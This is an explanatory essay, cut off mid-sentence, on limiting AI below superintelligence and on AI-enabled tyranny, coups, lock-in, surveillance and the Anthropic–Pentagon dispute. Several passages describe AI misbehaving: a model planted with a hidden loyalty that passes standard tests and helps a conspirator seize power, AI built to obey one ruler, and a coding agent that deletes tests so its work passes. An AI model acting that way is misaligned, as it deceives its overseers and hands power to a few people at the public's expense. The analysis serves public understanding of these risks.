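# Whether advanced AI can be made safe without superintelligence, and whether permanent tyranny is the nearer danger

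## What exactly is in dispute?

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. By most accounts nobody has built it yet, but a growing number of companies say they aim to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) names Meta and Alibaba among them, as well as laboratories devoted almost entirely to that goal. Many of the people who want to stop or delay superintelligence do not oppose AI in general. They want the new drugs and better software, and they think people can have nearly all of these benefits without it. The dispute is over whether a world with those benefits but no superintelligence could exist, and whether it would last.

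In a world with advanced AI but no superintelligence, hospitals would use AI to read scans and design medicines. Laboratories would use it to search through proteins and materials, and governments would use it to find security flaws in their own networks before attackers do. People would decide what each system is for, and the law would forbid anyone to train or run AI beyond a fixed size. The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a detailed version in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He asks governments to cap the computation used to train and run AI and to make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, while companies go on selling everything else. He writes that people might choose to build more powerful systems later, once they have the science and the institutions to do it safely.

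Opponents reply that this world would not be stable, because tools turn into agents, algorithms improve, rivals race, and the authority that enforces the limits may itself become a tyranny. Some think superintelligence is the way out of tyranny. The underlying disagreement is about which danger is nearer. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The others are mass death and a permanent bad order, either of which people could bring about with much weaker machines.

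### The terms

An AI system is general if it can do many kinds of task. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman at one thing and can do nothing else. A chatbot that debugs a program, drafts a lease and explains a poem is general, even if specialists beat it at all three. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses an existing formal measure of general ability, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it treats intelligence as a continuum, with no natural line between "human-level" and "super". The report's rough marker for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

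Autonomy is how much a system does between one human instruction and the next. A translation program has almost none. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human input, might work for days on a single instruction to rewrite a large program in another programming language, choosing its own steps. Aguirre's argument depends on the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls AI without all three "tool AI", and he thinks people can govern its risks as they govern those of other powerful technologies.

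People use the word "superintelligence" for very different levels of ability. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold very high. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. The bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 sets it far lower. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, that might already include some models on sale in late 2026. President Trump has also ordered that US documents say "super intelligence" wherever they used to say "artificial intelligence",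 because "artificial" sounded fake to him, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An official US text on "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary chatbots.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. A mild form plausibly exists already, since models help create and select the training data for the next generation, as Genewein and colleagues note. In the strong form, AI does all of the research. Strategists care about the strong form, Amadori and colleagues explain, because once the pace depends on AI rather than human staff, any lead widens at an accelerating rate, so a few months' advantage could become permanent. It isn't clear that progress would accelerate like this. Experiments still take time, chips and electricity, and progress in such loops often levels off,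 as it did with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing itself.

An AI is aligned, in Aguirre's phrase, if it "reliably does what humans want it to do". A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests is misaligned in a small way if it deletes the tests. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, distinguishes alignment from control, meaning whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves. Alignment doesn't rule out tyranny, because a system that does exactly what a dictator wants is aligned with the dictator. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that competition may lead to catastrophe even with an aligned system, because those who don't put power first tend to lose influence to those who do.

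Lock-in is a state of society, or the rule of a group or a system, that those living under it can no longer change. Other definitions are looser. One, collected in the LessWrong post *what is lock in*, requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time, so a just constitution could qualify as well as a police state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives an example of harmful lock-in. A regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could far more easily secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters. Lock-in may not require a regime. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people lose influence without anyone seizing power, because institutions come to depend on AI instead of on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes that hypothesis and judges its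 forecasts rather unlikely.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check at the University of Waterloo and found no errors, though his draft of a human-readable version still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. Genewein and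 colleagues also list more practical feats. AI moved a codebase of 500,000 lines into a new language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Yet Genewein and colleagues write of human-level general AI as still to come, because today's models, though superhuman in many respects, are not general enough. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a post of 22 November in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further. He wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that the remaining gaps are know-how in particular fields, "plumbing and experimentation".

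Some people reject this picture. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams' report on Wang's post, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and says the danger is "the technofascists" who control the software. Others accept that AI has progressed but expect progress to slow as research gets harder and costs rise. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. It is weaker evidence about medicine or government, because a machine can check each answer in mathematics but not in most of life. Wang runs a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, although the rest of his post is a warning.

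There are also doubts about the concept of superintelligence, including from people who use it. Genewein and colleagues point out that any definition relative to humans will keep shifting, because people with better tools become more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one. AI ability may also stay uneven, far above human level in some fields and below it in others, so there would be no single day on which superintelligence arrived. That would complicate a law banning it, but wouldn't make a system that is superhuman in most fields any less dangerous.

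### Five claims

A limited path is any plan to develop and use advanced AI while preventing superintelligence or delaying it for a long time. The argument for a limited path consists of five claims, and people who accept some often reject others.

1. The nearest dangers come from AI weaker than superintelligence. Common Dreams lists mass surveillance, manipulation of opinion and automated warfare among the things that existing systems can do, and Aguirre expects wider access to destructive technology to make physical catastrophes much more likely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the danger of police-state oppression but ranks it below AI systems that stop being "passive tools", which it treats as the greater and less reversible risk. Both views can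 be true, since the nearest danger need not be the worst.

2. Means short of superintelligence can meet those dangers. Aguirre thinks that good tools would strengthen defence and help people to govern AI itself. The doubt concerns contests. Cheap, modest AI may be enough for most office work, but in cyber-defence both sides gain from using the strongest model they can get, so a defender who respects a limit may lose to an attacker who doesn't.

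3. People can hold capability at that level. Tools have to remain tools, and the frontier has to stop moving. Aguirre relies on the fact that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Even so, the website of his essay, Keep The Future Human, calls tool AI manageable only "probably, in principle". Against him stands the fall in costs. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops by a factor of four each year. After six years that is a factor of about 4,000 (4 to the sixth power), and work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million. Watching a few giant companies is a different job from watching everyone with that kind of money.

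4. Holding it there does not itself produce tyranny. A limit needs inspectors and punishments. The bill from Sanders and Casar provides for up to twenty years in prison, a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and a cabinet-level agency that monitors frontier systems throughout their life. Its sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The worry, which those who see AI as a normal technology press hard, is that hardly anyone needs a nuclear weapon for daily work, whereas a great many people use AI for it.

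5. The cost of waiting is bearable. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure diseases, end scarcity and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. If they are right, some people will die for want of it during a long delay, and everyone will live for longer with whatever dangers only superintelligence could remove. Aguirre answers that tools would supply nearly all of the benefits.

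The plan depends on some of these claims more than others. Someone who thinks superintelligence itself is the nearest danger will reject the first claim and want a limit on capability even more. But if nobody can limit capability at all, the rest of the plan hardly matters. A limit could also partly succeed by holding for ten or fifteen years before it fails, and that would be enough for some of its supporters.

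### The camps

- *Limit and build tools.* Aguirre would close off AI that is at once autonomous, general and superhuman, and his later essays, in the summary of the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, add limits on access and guardrails outside the AI system itself.
- *Ban outright.* Sanders and Casar want a permanent prohibition at home and agreements to extend it abroad, while the draft treaty would halt progress before AI can automate AI research.
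- *Slow down.* The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposes a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).
- *Race carefully.* Some who expect the first builder to gain overwhelming power want a coalition of democracies to stay ahead and then press its rivals into restraint.
- *Hand over to aligned AI.* Others would deliberately give AI systems final authority over government or society once alignment is good enough, a step that Wang rejects.
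- *Treat AI as normal technology.* The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect profound effects, but on the scale of the internet and at a pace to which societies can adapt.

According to Amadori and colleagues, those who would race to build superintelligence and those who fear extinction both think it may come within years and would overwhelm any opponent. They disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control. The companies are divided internally too. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the ban, and says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, which was then Republican. Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in.

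People divide differently over the fear of tyranny. Prescod-Weinstein shares that fear but denies that superintelligence is coming at all. Amadori and colleagues find that some people who expect AI to replace much human work, but not to overturn the existing economic or military order, also warn of extreme concentration of power and mass manipulation. For them, even a perfectly effective ban on superintelligence would leave the main danger in place.

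## How could AI short of superintelligence make a bad social order permanent?

Totalitarian governments try to remake the people they rule. A single party under a leader imposes an official ideology on everyone and controls the police, the army, the press and the economy. In the twentieth century such governments killed more than 100 million civilians, but the main ones didn't last long. Hitler's fell after less than thirteen years, Mao's system began to soften soon after his death in 1976, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, thinks these regimes ended largely through luck and not because they had to, so a future one might be permanent.

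Caplan admits that the evidence is limited to a few cases, and he counts the Soviet bloc countries as roughly one because their collapses were so closely connected. Ordinary dictatorships, which want obedience and care less about what people believe, have been much more durable, and he thinks they may still be the most common form of government. A lock-in could therefore produce an ordinary police state. The totalitarian cases are still useful because they show what stopped rulers who were willing to kill millions.

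### What has ended tyrannies, and what AI would change

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian regime's end. Caplan considers succession the most important. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, but neither left power to someone who would rule the same way. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and allowed some of Stalin's critics to publish. A generation later the Politburo, the party's top committee, appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control.

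Caplan argues that economic failure didn't force these changes. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came in comparatively good times, under leaders who were no longer willing to accept the harm. This is good evidence that misery alone doesn't bring down a regime, but poor economic performance may still have contributed, since Caplan himself thinks that senior officials lost faith when they saw how much richer other countries were.

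In a summary of the chapter for Econlib (2005), he says the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He had in mind brain scans to expose secret sceptics in the party, genetic selection for docility, and drugs or treatments that keep the ruler alive. A language model would be a cheaper substitute for the brain scan. It could read everything an official has written or said on the telephone over thirty years and estimate his loyalty. Models can already read that much, though it's far from clear how accurate their estimates would be.

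Even a fallible test would help a regime. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of 10,000 candidates for high office are secret sceptics, and that the test catches 90 percent of the sceptics while wrongly excluding 5 percent of the loyal. Ten sceptics and 9,405 loyalists get through. If the party then picks a leader at random, the chance of picking a sceptic falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. Over a hundred successions, or perhaps two thousand years, the chance of at least one sceptical leader falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because sceptics would learn what the test detects and some people who were loyal when tested would later change their minds.

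Keeping the ruler alive would make the test unnecessary. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. No present AI can provide such medicine, but supporters of a limited path want AI tools for this kind of medical problem. Caplan would not hold the research back, because he thinks it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk of tyranny in the distant future.

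A ruler also needs people who carry out orders. In August 1991 hard-line communists tried to depose Gorbachev and failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs a great many other people, who can refuse. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* retells a standard story that links the modern rise of democracy to military technology. If that story is right, ordinary people may lose some political influence when armies no longer need them.

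An armed drone that patrols a street and fires at anyone who breaks a curfew needs little more than good perception. A regime would need agents that work reliably across a wide range of tasks, at roughly human level, to replace the officer who chooses the target or the clerk who lists suspects. But it wouldn't have to replace everyone. If machines do the work of nine soldiers in ten, a dictator can pay, watch and promote the rest much more carefully.

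Popular revolt has probably mattered less than people like to think. The economist Ludwig von Mises held that dictators must follow public opinion or lose power to a revolution. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replies that Mises seriously overestimated this threat. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept a whole country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Because revolt is a small threat, Caplan's chapter treats surveillance as unimportant, since it would catch more dissidents but not the sceptics inside the party. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, nevertheless lists surveillance among the things Caplan thinks could make totalitarianism far more stable.

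The guide misreports the chapter, but its version may be closer to the truth about AI. Older surveillance needed police officers to listen, so it could cover only a few people at a time. A model that transcribes and sorts every conversation can cover the party's own officials as well as the public. This change needs the weakest AI of all those in question. It also matters more when combined with machines that can replace soldiers, because crowds often win when soldiers refuse to shoot.

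People's work protects them in a different way. A government that imprisons too many of its people loses their labour and taxes, and those who remain can strike. Hadshar expects AI eventually to do most or all valuable work, after which most people would have nothing to withhold. Governments could live on revenue from the AI industry and neglect their citizens, as some oil-rich autocracies do. The oil states suggest that this neglect can start well before machines do all the work. But removing the protection completely would require AI and robots about as good as people at almost every job, which is far more than a surveillance system requires. Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about the moderate kind that has occurred before.

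Foreign countries have ended tyrannies by force and by example. Force ended the Nazi regime, which faced no serious opposition at home and might have lasted for Hitler's lifetime under a more cautious foreign policy. Soviet officials who travelled abroad were swayed by seeing that people there lived better. A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it loses foreign ideas, and after some generations it may be so weak that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be most stable if no free countries were left, either under a single world government or because every state was totalitarian.

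A closed country could also keep up without borrowing from abroad if AI did its research. It would need its own supply of chips and AI capable of most scientific work, which is not far from human-level general AI. AI might spare dictators some mistakes too. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan explains such failures partly by the fear of bringing bad news to the top. An AI has no career to lose by reporting it, although its developers can easily train it to flatter.

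### Seizing power

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides dystopias from which humanity could not recover into three types, based on who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the social order and imposes it on everyone else. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anybody wants the order, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In a desired dystopia, most people want the order but are mistaken.

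A coup is the obvious way into an enforced dystopia. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a report in 2025 on how AI might help a few people carry one out. They worry about AI that is loyal to one person, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

A head of state could gradually replace soldiers, police and civil servants with AI systems that are openly designed to obey him personally. Each replacement may look like an ordinary cost saving. When he cancels an election, the people who would have refused to enforce the decision no longer hold those jobs. The same can happen inside a company whose chief executive lays off staff and answers only to the board.

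*Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post about routes to lock-in, describes how someone could take control using an AI model with a hidden loyalty. A person with access to the training process gives the model a secret aim of favouring them in political decisions. The model passes the standard tests because the aim affects its behaviour only in particular circumstances. Governments and businesses then install it in critical infrastructure. The conspirator uses this advantage to take control, then uses surveillance to make organised dissent nearly impossible. The post cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) and Marks and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models can carry hidden objectives that are hard to detect in normal use. Planting such an objective in a laboratory does not show that someone could use one to carry out a coup, and the post says that there is little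 empirical work on the subject.

A group with exclusive access to the best AI may not need to tamper with anything. Hadshar compares such a group to a company that suddenly has ten or a hundred times as many staff, all working round the clock, while its competitors stay the same size. She imagines the group relying less on robot armies than on turning public opinion against its opponents and offering other powerful people whatever they want in return for letting its plans go ahead.

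How capable the AI must be depends on the method. Open loyalty works only when machines can do the jobs of the people they replace. A crude hidden loyalty might be just a phrase that makes a system shut down, which present models could manage. A model would need to be much more capable to judge when a coup is under way and how to help. For exclusive access, the size of a group's lead matters more than the absolute level of its AI, so systems well short of superintelligence could give it a dangerous advantage if everyone else's were much worse.

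Caplan doubts that anyone could keep such a lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, had suggested in 2006 that a country with a breakthrough in AI might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan answered that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. That is a fair objection to plans for conquering the world, which would take years, but a coup in one country might need a lead of only a few weeks.

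Nearly everyone, including most of the present elite, would lose from a coup of this kind, so strong resistance seems likely. Hadshar accepts this as the best objection to her view, but gives several reasons why the resistance might fail. People might not notice in time, because companies and governments keep their capabilities and deals secret and because the early stages look like ordinary corruption. A war or mass unemployment might occupy everyone's attention. Rising returns on investments could make many influential people richer and less inclined to object. Events might also move too fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and parliaments would be in that position if AI sped up technology but not their own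 work.

Remedies that make one kind of coup harder can make another easier. Auditors could search models for hidden loyalties before anybody installs them. But a well-meaning company might have planted one so that it could disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, and the audit would remove that protection. Government oversight of AI companies likewise makes a coup by a company harder and a coup by the government easier. Hadshar leans towards giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists AI as good as the executive's, which at least avoids this trade-off.

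### Drift without a coup

The other route is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and described how this could happen in the economy, culture and the state. In their account, employers replace workers with AI, which then takes over managers' decisions, so people lose both their wages and their say over what gets made. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, and some of it exploits their weaknesses. Officials leave decisions to AI because it is effective, and voters lose the means to influence those decisions.

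Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. People without wages have little to bargain with, and those who get all their news through AI may not find out what has happened. In Hadshar's scenario for the United States, elections continue, but the parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems from the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in. That would fall between Ord's undesired and desired dystopias, with a small group benefiting from it.

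Only the later stages of this drift need very advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI systems that become more capable than human experts in many connected fields, and systems that were far better in nearly all fields would be superintelligent. Someone who thinks a limit on capability will hold can therefore expect the drift to stop partway, leaving people less powerful than before but still necessary.

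In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that in these scenarios every change strengthens the next and nobody resists enough to matter. He finds this hard to reconcile with past resistance to new machines. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, with its tradition of regulation and job protection, might absorb the shock in a way that the United States would not.

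He adds that if enough people believe superintelligence is coming, they may start movements and push for laws before it arrives, which can change what companies build or stop them from building it. He calls this kind of break a "social singularity". Predicting disempowerment might therefore help prevent it.

Some of these examples are less encouraging than they look. England industrialised despite the machine-breakers, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of their revolts was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and they'd have much less if AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much. Resistance has to come while employers and governments still need people, but on Hadshar's account many people would be distracted or comfortable during that period. Jedlička also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order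 for decades, or fix a society's path permanently. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolution but assume that security forces with AI would suppress it. Their argument depends heavily on that assumption, and the coup scenarios depend on it too.

The differences between countries are harder to explain away. If one country kept its people employed and in charge while another did not, citizens of both could compare the results, much as Soviet officials once did. The most likely reply is that competition would reduce these differences. A country that kept people in jobs that AI did better might grow more slowly or defend itself less well, and would then have to copy its rivals or give way to them. Nobody knows how large that disadvantage would be. Jedlička's critique makes a quiet worldwide slide look unlikely, but a slide in some countries, with fierce conflict along the way, remains quite plausible.

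### Would permanent tyranny come before extinction?

Some people who fear AI-enabled tyranny argue that AI is bound to make stable totalitarianism possible before misaligned systems could wipe out humanity. Such a regime needs surveillance of everyone, autonomous weapons and AI that helps to run internal security, and they say all of this takes weaker AI than extinction would. If they are right, a limit set just below superintelligence would prevent the extinction but leave the tyranny possible.

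Seizing power doesn't require AI, since generals staged coups long before there were computers. Holding power for decades doesn't strictly require it either; the Soviet Communist Party ruled for over seventy years with informers and card indexes. But with AI, countries where independent courts, free newspapers and a professional army now stand in the way of a dictator might become as vulnerable as countries without them, and a regime that would have lasted thirty years might last a hundred.

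Holding power for thousands of years is a much harder problem. Rulers die and their heirs see things differently. *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, another EA Forum post, adds a biological reason. Traits that help people have children would spread through the population and change the psychology the regime has to manage. The rulers would change too. A dictator may want his family to reign for ever, but chance affects which traits his descendants inherit, and the post argues that such plans nearly always fail within a few generations. Genetic engineering might slow this down. The post makes an exception for artificial rulers that don't evolve.

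Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman build their argument on that exception in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to create institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The values need not be tyrannical. Examples in Forethought's online version, *AGI and Lock-in*, include making all future decisions democratically and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

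Their argument starts from the point that a founder's written constitution holds little information and later generations have to interpret it. With AGI, the founder could leave a mind, which might be a new AI system with the right values or an emulation, a so far hypothetical copy of a human brain running on a computer. Whenever a case arose that the founder had not foreseen, officials could ask the stored mind and get a fairly unambiguous answer.

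Digital storage would keep the mind from changing by accident. Suppose there are three copies, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at any given place between inspections. If the majority decides, an error survives only when at least two copies fail at the same place. With p as the chance that one copy fails, the chance that the majority is wrong is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a trillion. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000 trillion. Somebody would have to keep replacing the hardware and store the copies where no single fire could destroy them all, but these are ordinary engineering problems.

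Error correction can protect stored data, but a government has to do more than store data. An AI that runs a society for a thousand years will have to learn, and what it learns might change how it understands its own aims. The regime could guard against this by regularly comparing the working system with the original, but the original would have to understand a world it had never seen. Nobody has built anything like this, so the claim about millions of years is an inference from how computers work. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own case that this century may be the most important one, and calls the blog's treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues make a more careful case, but it also depends on the AGI-run order surviving rivals and disasters. Hadshar suggests that rival powers might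 use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world, though she isn't sure that this is technically possible.

For the longest kind of lock-in, the ordering argument also has to assume that the AI a regime needs is weaker than the AI extinction would require. Its supporters haven't established this. The regime needs general AI at about human level, not just surveillance and drones. Millions of copies of a human-level system, working quickly and together, might be able to overpower humanity if they were misaligned. In that case both dangers would arrive at about the same time.

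The argument also compares only how capable the AI must be, but a dictator needs it to be obedient as well. Systems that replace an army have to obey him even in a crisis. If they are misaligned, he has disarmed his human supporters and given his weapons to systems that nobody controls. Progress in making AI obey could therefore bring tyranny closer while making loss of control less likely. A dictator who rushes to deploy AI might also cause the loss of control himself. Even if tyranny becomes possible first, it need not happen first, because somebody has to want it and impose it against opposition, such as that of Jedlička's strikers and voters.

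The consequences for the limited path are mixed. If Aguirre's limits also kept companies from building human-level general agents, they would block the method that Finnveden and colleagues describe. They would do much less about a dictatorship that lasts for fifty years on surveillance, drones and loyal software. To become permanent, such a dictatorship would only have to stay in power until human-level general AI becomes available, and there is no obvious reason to expect a government that answers to nobody to keep to limits on AI in the meantime.

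## How much of this can today's AI already do?

### Surveillance

Chinese police have bought facial-recognition software for years. In 2018 a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether such purchases reduce protest. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public-security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They compared these by prefecture (the level of government below the province) with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that the news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

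When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the software works, because if police buy the most where they expect protest, the places with the most software may have more unrest even if the software helps.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round the problem. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings people out, but police purchases don't affect the weather. The researchers used an algorithm to identify the weather that made local protest more likely on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. They found that the same weather led to less protest where police already owned more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the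 stock of facial recognition cut the weather's effect on protest by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

The weather is random but the purchases aren't, so something else about the well-equipped prefectures might explain the result. The researchers found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that well-run, modern prefectures simply have less protest. Past unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders didn't explain the result either. But the main estimate is fairly imprecise, and is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in only two of its four versions.

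This is good evidence that narrow AI, of a kind that predates chatbots, helps an autocracy prevent local protest. It doesn't show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't interpret it that way. The study also doesn't examine whether AI can find the sceptics inside the party, who worried Caplan more than protesters did.

It does bear on his hope that tyrannies fall behind free countries, because in this industry, at least, repression funded innovation. Firms whose first police contract followed unrest produced about ten more software products within two years of the contract than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50 percent. Some of these products were for ordinary commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting.

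### Military use and the dispute over Claude

A dispute between the US military and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, has revealed a good deal about how armed forces use AI. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. The department also gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop agents for various parts of its work, according to a Russian-language report by AFN.by.

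Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, according to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Defense Department AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), defended military AI in general and said his company had worked to supply it. But he argued that some uses could undermine democratic values and that today's technology can't perform others safely and reliably.

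The department saw this as a company trying to overrule the military. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by Common Dreams, called the media's account of the dispute fake and said the department was asking only to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". He said the restrictions might jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions.

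On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and Hegseth made the decision formal on 3 March. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in the department's work. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

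The first court ruled for the company on 27 August. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". The relevant law defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith does not meet that definition. She also found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. But she accepted, as MeriTalk reports, that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes.

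On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the department under the other law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded them. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably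 agree to a rehearing.

Nothing in the dispute proves that the department used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or had firm plans to. The uses Anthropic lists are staff work, and people still give the orders and carry them out. A model that declines certain tasks could hinder a government a little, as soldiers and officials have done by disobeying orders. But if the September ruling stands, the department may exclude a supplier because its model can refuse, and buy from a more compliant one. Restrictions by a single company are therefore a weak barrier to a government that wants to remove them.

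The department still has a serious argument. Software that stops working during a battle could get soldiers killed, and voters never elected Anthropic to decide what their army may do. But a rule allowing "all lawful purposes" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and someone seizing power may be able to change the law.

### Persuasion

Hadshar imagined a group using the best AI to turn public opinion against its opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people skilled at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with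 an AI.

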